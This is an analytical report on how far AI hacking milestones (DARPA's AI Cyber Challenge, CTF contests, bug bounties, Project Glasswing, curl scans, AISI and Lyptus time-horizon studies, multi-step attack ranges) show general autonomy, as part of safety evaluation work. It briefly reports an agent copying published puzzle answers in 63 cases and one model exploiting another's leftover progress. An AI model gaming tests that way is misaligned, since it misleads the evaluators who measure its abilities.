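Gary Marcus doubted that Mythos Preview's gains were general, and made several versions of the sceptical case during 2026. In April, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he found it telling that the report had "very little about overall capabilities". He added that an AI doesn't have to be generally intelligent to cause harm, and that Mythos might do serious damage even if it was unreliable outside fields like coding and maths. This second point seems right, since a cyber milestone can be a good reason to patch software faster even if it is a poor reason to change a forecast about accounting. His inference from the report's limited coverage of overall capabilities is much weaker, because Anthropic's system card for the model did describe large general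 gains.

Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, also objected that the tests were easier than real attacks, that open models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that the model was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. His point about open models is best supported for discovery. Epoch AI reports that the startup AISLE claims even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. For exploit development, Epoch AI estimates that the jump was 3 to 13 months ahead of trend (90% confidence interval), and even the low end is a substantial gain. None of the three objections is directly about whether hacking ability carries over to other work.

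In May, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the techniques behind Mythos probably work best in fields like coding and maths, where a computer can formally verify an answer. He credited much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and automatic checkers, and expected them to help less with less formal problems. He also predicted that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online work.

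Marcus applied the same reasoning to mathematics in October, after OpenAI released a large set of new results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he wrote that the system could be a real step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of the proof checker Lean "with no generality whatsoever". OpenAI had disclosed neither its training methods nor the failure rate. As the 60 attempts illustrate, outsiders who see only the successes can't tell how reliable a model is on any one attempt.

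Many researchers share Marcus's broader view that AI ability is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it "jagged", warns that a single metric can't easily capture it, and notes that simple errors can derail multi-step projects. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. Users can therefore have little idea how reliable a model will be on the next task, even if it is very good on average.

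### Level and trend

None of this yet shows that cyber milestones are bad indicators. Sceptics often give evidence that hacking is easier for AI than most other work, which is a claim about the level of ability. Their conclusion also requires a claim about the trend, that hacking ability grows for different reasons than other abilities do.

Suppose a model's time horizon is 16 hours in hacking and one hour in legal research, and the same general improvements double both every four months. Legal research will reach 16 hours after four doublings, or 16 months. Hacking is an excellent leading indicator here, even though it is far easier for this model. If legal research doubled only every eight months, a forecaster who knew this could still predict that it would reach 16 hours after 32 months.

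Now suppose the developer trains the model on thousands of hacking exercises, and its hacking horizon jumps to 64 hours while legal research stays on its old path. A forecaster who responded by predicting an earlier date for legal research would be wrong. Hacking fails as an indicator here because the training improved it without improving legal research.

METR's data suggest a difference in level, since METR found similar exponential trends in several domains but at different absolute levels. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, maths contests and programming, doubling every two to six months. The data were noisy, though. These benchmarks also mostly have definite answers, so they are better evidence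 that AI improves at similar rates across checkable fields than that it improves at those rates in other work.

The features on the list affect the trend to different degrees. Models have always had the advantage of working with text, so it mainly raises their level of performance. Parallel attempts can also steepen the trend if budgets grow, because more spending turns up more vulnerabilities even with the same model. Quick checking is the biggest threat to hacking as an indicator of broader capability, because it also affects how models learn. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, Wei points out that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. He considers this asymmetry one of the most important ideas in AI now that reinforcement learning works broadly.

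In Redwood Research's edition of his essay, Greenblatt makes the most detailed case for different trends. He argues that easy checking helps both when a company trains a model and when the model is working, since it can keep testing and improving its answer. He estimated that the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected it to be about four times as long. He also thinks the horizon on these tasks is growing faster than exponentially, because each further doubling is easier for a model that can find and fix its own mistakes. He thinks judgement and "taste" are improving substantially more slowly because, outside fields where models are heavily trained, they depend mostly on pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text.

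If Greenblatt is right, AI is improving faster at checkable work than at other work, and forecasters who extrapolate from hacking to work that depends on judgement will expect progress too early. But his estimates come largely from demonstrations and his own experiments, with no controlled comparison across fields. He also noted a smaller gap, a factor of two or three, between METR's tasks and a random selection of internal tasks at AI companies, and this gap didn't seem to be growing quickly. His findings were one reason he nearly doubled his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to just under 30%.

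Hacking has plenty of training data and evaluation metrics. Mineault and colleagues also argue that progress concentrates in fields where both are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce.

A small experiment suggests that some of the progress from training on checkable problems carries over to open-ended work, though a method designed for open-ended tasks can do much better on them. *J-Zero* (2026) tested R-Zero, an earlier method in which a model trains itself without outside data by treating its own most common answer as correct, which works only for problems with definite answers. On two small models, R-Zero raised average scores by 4.7 and 4.3 points on checkable tests and by 3.1 and 2.3 points on open-ended ones. J-Zero, a newer method that also trains the model to judge answers, raised the open-ended scores by 11.2 and 10.2 points. Points on different tests aren't strictly comparable,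 and these models are tiny next to Mythos Preview.

### Software and mathematics

Defenders of cyber milestones can accept most of Ptacek's list and reply that many other kinds of work share these features. Programmers also work in text and run automatic tests. Mathematicians can check proofs with Lean, as Anthropic did in August 2026 when Claude and a staff member produced a Lean version of a new result in number theory. Ptacek himself places vulnerability research at the top of software development skill. A jump in hacking ability could therefore be good evidence of progress in a very large class of work.

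Greenblatt's own trials support this. After he spent an hour or two writing guidance, his AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects. The code was poor and the agents often set bad priorities, but they could recover from most mistakes because they could keep testing and fixing. This work differs from finding one flaw in 60 attempts because each improvement built on the last.

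The class doesn't include all software tasks, though. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, concludes that a task's verifiability matters more than its difficulty. Current systems are strong where they can run a test or reproduce a crash. There is less evidence that they do well at tasks such as writing accurate documentation or judging whether a set of tests is any good, where bad work can look fine and is hard to audit. Work on old codebases is also hard to check, because much of what the software is supposed to do exists only as accumulated context. Benchmarks mostly measure checkable tasks, so their scores overstate how well the systems do on the rest.

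AI research is split in the same way. Greenblatt thinks fairly little of it is easy to check, because most of it needs either expensive experiments or good judgement about what to try. On a hard research task, his agents made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress, and their poor choice of ideas was a major limit. A forecaster waiting for an AI that can run a month-long research project could reasonably take a hacking milestone as evidence about building tools and coding experiments to a precise design, but as much weaker evidence about deciding which experiments are worth running.

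### Telling the two apart

The most direct test would follow several generations of models on two sets of long tasks, one easy to check and one hard to check, with the same scaffold and token budget throughout. If hacking is merely easier, the gap between the two time horizons, measured in doublings, should stay roughly constant. If hacking ability grows for different reasons, the gap should widen or vary unpredictably. AISI put the doubling time for its cyber tasks at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. That acceleration fits either account, so a forecaster would need figures for hard-to-check tasks over the same months to interpret it.

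Testers could also publish success rates for both single and repeated attempts. According to Epoch AI's list of cyber benchmarks, OpenAI counts a model as passing one of its internal cyber ranges if any of 16 tries succeeds, while AISI reports average progress over single attempts. With 16 independent tries, a model that succeeds only 17% of the time would still pass about 95% of the time. Large gains on single attempts, especially on tasks with few checks along the way, would be evidence of the reliability that other long tasks need. Gains that appear only with many attempts would support the view that hacking is a special kind of task.

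Heelan proposes comparing two tasks whose results are not easy to check. If companies successfully sell AI agents that run production systems, he would take that as a sign that the same models could also operate inside an adversary's network, because mistakes have serious consequences in both jobs. Success at attacking networks should likewise be a sign that models can run production systems. If models that get better at attacking defended networks also get better at running live systems safely, the two skills probably share a cause.

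## What competitions, bug bounties and real software show

Hardly any public cyber milestone measures only the model. A contest result also depends on the engineers who built the scaffold, and a count of flaws depends on how much someone spent searching. Companies choose which results to announce. Using a milestone as evidence about autonomy therefore requires working out how much of it came from the model.

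### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge is probably the best-documented milestone. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed that final using the organisers' records and the finalists' code. (Many of them work at Georgia Tech, which was also part of the winning team.)

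The final ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each system had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits to spend across 53 software projects. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them handmade so that no model could have seen them in training. A working repair earned up to six points, and proving that a flaw existed earned up to two. Last-minute answers earned half the usual points.

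According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The finalists also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

Better models surely account for some of the improvement since the semifinal, but the organisers also replaced a tightly restricted computing environment with one that the teams ran themselves. They also no longer required a system to find a flaw before it could earn points for repairing it.

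To see how much the language models contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the planted flaws. A fuzzer uses no language model and feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, helped by being run only on the parts of each project that contained one. The competing systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of that advantage. For 15 of those 22, the organisers had shown the systems a recent change to the code, which narrowed the search a lot. The models therefore made a real contribution, but a much smaller one than the 86% figure suggests.

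The ranking depended even less on the models. Team Atlanta won with 393 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219. Team Atlanta won mainly because its system kept running while those of its closest rivals stopped partway through. Trail of Bits avoided the most advanced reasoning models. Theori gave its models the most freedom and would have come second without a 16-point penalty for inaccurate submissions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that just applied standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

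The work was a queue of separate jobs, similar to METR's example of a thousand one-hour maths problems, and the organisers supplied the tools for building and testing each project. Running unattended for six days is therefore weak evidence of long-horizon agency. Most of the credit for staying online that long belongs to the human engineers.

DARPA also advertised an average cost of about $152 per competition task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of one successful submission, which could be a proof, a repair, a verdict on someone else's bug report or a bundle linking several of these. The teams spent $359,000 in total, only $82,000 of it on language models. Dividing the total by the 72 different flaws in DARPA's count gives about $5,000 per flaw. That overstates what one team would pay, because seven teams duplicated each other's work and also paid for repairs,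 but it leaves out two years of salaries.

The systems also worked outside the contest. DARPA offered the finalists up to $10,000 per project to use them on important open-source software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 flaws by March 2026. But the teams themselves proposed which projects to examine and dealt with the maintainers.

### AI entries in hacking contests

In June 2025, Claude competed in an invitation-only contest for technology companies. Anthropic reports that it solved 13 of the 30 puzzles within an hour and was then in fourth place. Over the next two days it solved only two more and fell to 39th. This fits a system that quickly solves whatever it can and gains little from extra time. The two days are therefore better evidence than the first hour about whether Claude could do a month of independent research.

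Results also varied a lot between contests in the same year. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes a 20-puzzle event in which four of the seven AI agents solved 19 puzzles, and the best of them placed 20th among 403 registered teams. In a larger and more varied contest, the best agent solved 20 of 62 puzzles and placed 859th.

The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* also reports that one team spent about 500 hours building its system, while another spent 17 hours improving prompts for existing models. Both solved 19 of the 20 puzzles in the small contest. In the larger one, the 500-hour system solved 20 puzzles, while the other agents solved between two and five each. A good scaffold seems to have mattered much more when the tasks were varied, so a forecaster who attributed the larger contest's result to the model would overestimate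 the model's ability.

In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest between human-only teams and teams that used AI agents. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that people supervised the agents, so the contest didn't test AI alone. Teams with AI solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams, but among the top 5% of teams the ratio was 1.69. The best human-only team solved all 36 puzzles, and the best team with AI solved 32. Since teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, some of the overall gap may reflect which teams chose to use it. Only 46% of human-only teams solved any puzzles, compared with 73% of teams with AI, which suggests that many human-only teams weren't trying very hard.

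There have been three notable contest results in 2026:

- At BSidesSF, a system from Veria Labs solved all 52 puzzles and placed first among 688 teams. It ran several models on each puzzle at once and passed useful findings between them. However, Shapira notes that 16 teams had the same maximum score, so the ranking among them came down to a tiebreak.
- In July, an AI competitor came 18th in the general division of the final of Codegate, a South Korean contest, according to 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*. Observers there thought that it still fell short of human strategy and judgement on complex problems.
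- In Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams had accounts for AI agents. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that agent accounts earned 4.6% of all points. Fifteen teams cleared every challenge, up from three in 2025, but the challenges and the entrants had changed too.

The last of these results points to a growing problem. Contests used to provide a human baseline, but many of the strongest competitors now use AI. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a former member of a top international team, argues that the scoreboard in open contests, which anyone can enter from home, no longer measures human skill cleanly. An AI system that came 20th in both 2025 and 2026 could have improved enormously, because its opponents would have improved as well.

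Live contests still have the advantage of fresh puzzles. CTFusion, a study Shapira cites, ran three models on a public set of old puzzles and in five live contests. The average success rate was 14.4% on the old puzzles and 6.3% on the new ones. With web search, one agent nearly doubled its score on the old puzzles, and the logs included 63 cases of it copying a published answer.

### XBOW, Big Sleep and BountyBench

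In June 2025, an AI system from the startup XBOW reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a large bug bounty platform. XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. XBOW says the system found the flaws automatically, but that staff reviewed the reports before submission to comply with HackerOne's rules. The companies that received the reports then judged them.

XBOW's rank reflects volume as well as skill, and its engineers had built tools for choosing promising targets and confirming suspected flaws. The result is good evidence that AI can search widely with light supervision, but not that any single search was long or difficult.

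Google's Big Sleep is an AI agent that looks for flaws in widely used software. Google announced the agent's first real-world find, a flaw in the database program SQLite, in November 2024, and 20 flaws in open-source software in August 2025. According to Google, the agent found and reproduced each of the 20 flaws without human help, and an expert then checked each report before Google sent it to the maintainers. This is more autonomy than an AI has when it assists a person. But a list of 20 successes doesn't show how often the agent failed, and Google's staff decided where it should look.

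BountyBench, a benchmark from 2025, avoids that problem by fixing the targets in advance. It consists of 40 real flaws in 25 systems, for which companies had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. Each flaw provides three separate tasks. Shapira gives the best scores, with up to three attempts per task:

| Task | Best score | Flaws out of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect the flaw without being told about it | 12.5% | 5 |
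| Exploit a flaw after reading a description | 67.5% | 27 |
| Repair a flaw after reading a description | 90% | 36 |

Discovery was by far the hardest task for these agents, even though AI systems were finding many flaws in real software at the time. Both can be true because XBOW and Google could search many targets and count only the successes.

Discovery could also be hard simply because there are so many places to look, so the low score doesn't show that it takes long-horizon agency. Shapira describes another test, on 30 new web puzzles, in which a planning agent recognised the type of flaw in 23 cases and exploited it in all but four of those. The main difficulty in that test was identifying the type of flaw, and a longer run would help only if the model eventually thought of it.

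### RAND's human participants

The research organisation RAND directly tested how much people contribute. In its first study, novices and more technical users had eight hours to attempt hacking puzzles with help from the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference to their results, and hardly anyone solved the harder puzzles.

For the update, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each puzzle in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

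This is a large change in about eight months, but the models were newer and could also now run commands themselves. In the first study, a participant had to understand the chatbot's advice, carry it out correctly and report what happened. Some of the improvement probably came from removing this slow, error-prone step. Running the August 2025 models in Claude Code would show how much.

RAND's update is still some of the clearest evidence that AI has reduced the need for human help, because the puzzles were the same as before. It shows much less about long tasks, because the puzzles took the agent under an hour. Nobody was defending the targets either, and Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include active defenders. They also saw one model exploit progress that a different model had left on the target system, which made at least one run easier than it should have been.

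### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects early access to Mythos Preview so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded in public registers. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Registers take time to list flaws, so the final figures will probably be higher.

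Some participants described large benefits. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks on its own systems) in under three weeks. Amazon's cloud division said Mythos Preview had helped it strengthen code in some of its best-tested environments. Both companies have a lot of experience judging security tools, so their opinions deserve some weight. But Palo Alto Networks was also using OpenAI's models, and in these statements neither company compared what different models would find for the same money.

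The flaw counts are hard to interpret mainly because they depend on how much money was spent on searching. Anthropic's OpenBSD search cost under $20,000, so all of the $100 million in credits the company offered would pay for at least 5,000 such searches. OpenAI's Daybreak programme was also paying for searches over the same period. The companies must also have assigned many more staff to checking and fixing flaws, since none of the findings would otherwise appear in a register.

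The 21 organisations were also far from a random sample. Anthropic picked participants whose software matters to many people, and those participants had a strong reason to search hard in April and May. A useful comparison group would be similar companies that suddenly spent as much on searching with an older model, but no one has reported such a group.

### One flaw in curl

The open-source project curl provides an interesting contrast. Its software transfers data over networks and runs on billions of devices. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned its 178,000 lines of code and sent the results to Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer. The report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. As Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, explains, the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. They judged three to be false positives and the fifth to be "just a bug".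 (Epoch AI's summary gives four false positives, which counts the ordinary bug as one.)

Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws than earlier AI tools. Those tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, probably a dozen or more of them for security flaws. Epoch AI concluded that the earlier tools seemed to have found everything Mythos Preview could otherwise have found.

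What happened next makes that conclusion harder to accept:

- The June release fixed 18 flaws, as Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, reports. The security startup AISLE had found six of them.
- The release after that fixed another nine.
- Stenberg (2026), in *Tag Archives*, announced 22 more fixes for October. One was for a high-severity flaw, curl's first since 2023.

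That makes 49 flaws in three releases, found by many people over several months, compared with one from a single Mythos scan by one person. Some of the 49 may be in code written after May, and some of the people who found them probably had newer models. Even so, it seems very unlikely that curl had almost no flaws left to find in May. The low count in May was no better a measure of the model's ability than the high counts at the 21 organisations.

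Counts also depend on the people who receive the reports. In late May, Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and that he was spending almost all his time on them. The maintainers then accepted no security reports in July so that they could rest. A monthly count of reports would therefore fall in July even if AI's ability to find flaws in curl had not changed.

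The number of flaws credited to an AI also depends on who judges them and by what standard. In November, an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 security flaws in curl. Stenberg writes in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and dismissed the other four. By then they had deliberately raised the threshold for a low-severity flaw, so a few of the 36 might have qualified in May.

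### Why counts can't separate ability from searching

The formula for at least one success in n attempts also shows why flaw counts are so hard to interpret. If a program contains V equally hard flaws and each run has a chance p of finding any particular one, the expected number found after n independent runs is:

Flaws found = V × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

Take an invented program with 1,000 flaws, an old model that has a 0.5% chance of finding each flaw per run, and a new model that is twice as good:

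| Model | Runs | Flaws found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old (0.5% per run) | 100 | 394 |
| Old (0.5% per run) | 200 | 633 |
| New (1% per run) | 100 | 634 |

When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on p multiplied by n. Doubling the number of runs therefore has practically the same effect as doubling the model's ability, and someone who sees only the count can't tell which changed. If the model had not improved, the companies would have needed at least 3.6 times as many runs to reach 3.6 times the baseline, and more as the easy flaws ran out. Up to $100 million in new credits could plausibly have paid for those runs.

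The count can also fall as models improve. Suppose developers fix the 633 flaws that the old model found in 200 runs and then run the new model 100 times. Only 367 flaws remain, and the new model finds about 233 of them. It is twice as good but appears to have done much worse. In reality the fall would be steeper, because the old model would have found the easiest flaws first. This probably explains part of what happened in curl, and Stenberg pointed out that the first AI tools had more and easier bugs to find.

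A fair comparison would give both models the same code, scaffold and budget, and have the maintainers judge the results without knowing which model produced them. It would also report the cost of the runs that found nothing. Glasswing's participants had no reason to do this, since they wanted to fix their software and searching with a weaker model would have wasted their time.

Knowing how much human time each confirmed flaw takes would be even more useful for forecasting autonomy. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in discovery lies mostly in fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws matter. If so, people can leave more of the work to the model, which is a gain in autonomy that a flaw count wouldn't measure. The evidence from curl is mixed. Stenberg wrote that nonsense reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that reports often come with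 a working demonstration of the problem. But AI tools were still bad at telling a security flaw from an ordinary bug, and somebody had to read hundreds of lines to tell which it was.

The table below lists who did what in each case and how much the result is worth as evidence of autonomy.

| Milestone | Date | Human role | Independent check | Evidence about autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
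| AI Cyber Challenge final | August 2025 | Teams built the systems over two years; nobody intervened in the final | DARPA scored the entries; Zhang and colleagues reanalysed them | Six days of unattended work, but in many separate jobs |
| NeuroGrid contest | November 2025 | People supervised the AI agents | The contest platform checked answers | Weak, because people and AI worked together |
| Veria Labs at BSidesSF | 2026 | Engineers built a system that runs several models at once | Public standings confirm the score | Moderate for short puzzles; 15 other teams also solved everything |
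| Codegate final | July 2026 | Developers entered an AI competitor | The organisers ranked it | Moderate for short puzzles; it came 18th |
| XBOW on HackerOne | June 2025 | Staff built the search tools and reviewed reports | Companies judged the reports | Good for wide searches, weak for long tasks |
| Big Sleep's 20 flaws | August 2025 | Google chose where to search; an expert checked each report | Google sent the reports to the software's maintainers | Good for individual finds, with no failure rate |
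| BountyBench | 2025 | Researchers chose the flaws and set the tasks | Companies had already paid for the flaws | Agents needed a description of the flaw to do well |
| RAND's update | June 2026 | Researchers wrote simple prompts and dealt with stuck processes | RAND ran the test itself | Strong for short puzzles, weak for long tasks |
| Project Glasswing's flaw counts | April–May 2026 | Companies chose the code, then checked and fixed the flaws | Epoch AI counted entries in public registers | Weak, because spending rose at the same time |
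| Mythos scan of curl | May 2026 | One person ran the scan; maintainers judged the findings | Maintainers confirmed one of five flaws | Weak, because it was a single scan of heavily searched code |

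## What controlled cyber tests show

Laboratory tests avoid many of the problems with contests and flaw counts, so a higher score is much more likely to come from a better model. Most published trends in hacking ability come from short tasks that each test one or two skills. Cyber ranges and multi-stage scenarios provide less data but better evidence about how well a model can work autonomously on long tasks.

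### AISI's short tasks

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a suite of 96 short, self-contained tasks that test skills such as web exploitation or reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves without its source code). The tasks have four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. AISI uses 70 of the tasks for comparisons over time, and only eight of those are at the hardest level.

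To estimate its time horizons, AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, which could be too high or too low. It has the least data on long tasks. Only six take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for those six.

AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. A model with a 30-minute horizon needs four doublings to reach eight hours, which would take 32 months at the older rate and about 19 at the newer one. No single model was responsible for the newer estimate, since AISI got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out each model in turn. This check would not reveal an error that affects every model, such as a wrong human time for one of the long tasks.

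Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. AISI doesn't know whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The suite can't settle that question, because measuring a time horizon requires finding the task length at which a model starts to fail. Six tasks are also very few. A model that reliably solves 80% of hacking tasks that take 8 to 12 hours, and never solves the other 20%, would still get a perfect score on six of these tasks chosen at random about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). A perfect score is therefore compatible with an 80% horizon of about ten hours or one many times longer.

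Long tasks aren't necessarily the hardest for models, either. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded on AISI's expert-level tasks only 73% of the time with 50 million tokens. Part of the gap may come from the difference between versions. But some of these tasks seem hard because they require rare knowledge, and a forecast about long projects should give those tasks less weight.

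### Two independent sets of cyber horizons

In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), Peters, a software engineer, applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks that take humans from half a second to 25 hours. Peters found that the 50% horizon, the human time for tasks that a model completes with 50% success, doubled about every five months. The best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of six minutes, a tenth of what METR had found for software engineering.

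Peters called it a rough research note, and the six-minute figure was probably much too low. Each model got one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls, which is very few for a puzzle that takes people hours. The human times for the hardest puzzles came from the first team to solve each one in a contest, and an ordinary expert would have taken longer. But Peters also thought it nearly certain that some of the tasks were in the models' training data, which would make the horizon too long. AI helped estimate most of the other human times.

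In November 2025, Peters announced an extension of the study, led by Jack Payne, with repeated runs, tasks based on real vulnerabilities and a professional's time estimates. This became the first study from Lyptus Research, which Peters describes as an Australian not-for-profit AI safety group. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus used 291 tasks and ten security professionals. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both had 50% horizons of about three hours.

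Comparing the horizon lengths in the two studies would be very misleading. Going from six minutes to 3.1 hours takes about five doublings. The models behind those figures came out about ten months apart, so the horizon would have doubled every two months, far faster than either study's own trend. Most of the difference must come from the tasks, the human times and the limits on the models.

The doubling times agree much better, at about 5 months for Peters, 5.7 for Lyptus and 4.7 for AISI. One reason is that even if a method makes every model's horizon ten times too short, it still gives the right doubling time. A forecaster can therefore trust these rates more than any single horizon, provided the rates cover the same period. Lyptus got both 9.8 and 5.7 months from the same study just by changing the starting year.

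### How much the token budget matters

That defence of the doubling times fails if a test understates new models more than old ones, and a small token budget seems to do this. When Lyptus raised the budget for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At Lyptus's own rate of progress, the difference is worth:

- 10.5 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 3.4 times as long
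- log₂ 3.4 ≈ 1.8 doublings
- 1.8 doublings × 5.7 months ≈ 10 months

Changing the token budget alone therefore had about the same effect as ten months of progress. If one laboratory tests a model with two million tokens and another tests its successor with ten million, most of a year's apparent progress could come from the larger budget.

The size of this effect is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. A summary of *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes the larger-budget test as a rerun of the model's failures, and a second try helps even when the budget stays the same. If METR's success curve had a slope of β = 0.6 (an invented value) and every failure were bad luck, two tries would give an even chance of success on tasks where a single try succeeds 29% of the time. Those tasks are about 1.5 doublings longer than the original horizon, so a second try alone would raise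 the horizon from 3.1 hours to 8.6. Real failures mostly reflect tasks the model can't do, so the true effect of retrying is probably much smaller. A cleaner comparison would have rerun the successes too.

Other evidence strongly suggests that token budgets matter a lot. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI and Irregular each ran with unusually large budgets. Many older models soon stopped making progress, so extra tokens mostly added cost. Models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

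AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or five to six points per doubling. Further gains on hard tasks therefore take more and more tokens, since each additional five points or so requires doubling the budget again.

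But anyone with a serious purpose can easily afford these budgets. In AISI's test with the 50-million-token limit, an average run cost around $10. The trend data uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens to make models comparable, and AISI says that without the cap, models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied the effect of inference compute budgets on seven benchmarks, two in hacking and the rest in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Larger budgets helped substantially in several fields, and newer models usually got further with them. A trend measured at a small fixed budget will therefore tend to understate how fast the best achievable performance is rising, while comparing an old model on a small budget with a new one on a large budget will overstate it.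 The paper recommends that testers publish scores across a wide range of budgets, using the same range for each generation of models.

A model's ability to use a large token budget may be more informative about autonomy than its score at any one budget. A model that is still making progress after 40 million tokens has to keep track of what it tried, recognise dead ends and avoid going in circles. The tests make this easier than most jobs would. The software around the model summarises earlier work when the record gets too long, and in the hacking tests the model also received feedback on whether it had succeeded, so it never had to judge when the job was done.

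Another finding from McFadyen and colleagues suggests that the gains don't come only from repeated guessing. They compared one long attempt with several shorter ones on the same total budget. Splitting the budget worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks where the model's changes to its environment persist. If long attempts had helped only by allowing more guesses, splitting the budget should have worked well on those tasks too.

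### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A single attempt at one of AISI's ranges takes more work than one of its short tasks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. An earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14 hours, which shows how uncertain such estimates are.

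AISI counts the steps a model completes in The Last Ones, so the test could measure progress long before any model finished it. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. In April 2026, with up to 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

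The later steps take people longer, so a model's average number of completed steps makes it look closer to finishing than it is. The best single run in the earlier paper completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but AISI estimated that those steps make up only about 6 of the 14 hours (43%) an expert would need for all 32.

Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. In the earlier paper, the most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested never completed the attack. AISI noted that this version got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so its failure was not good evidence that it would struggle with industrial equipment.

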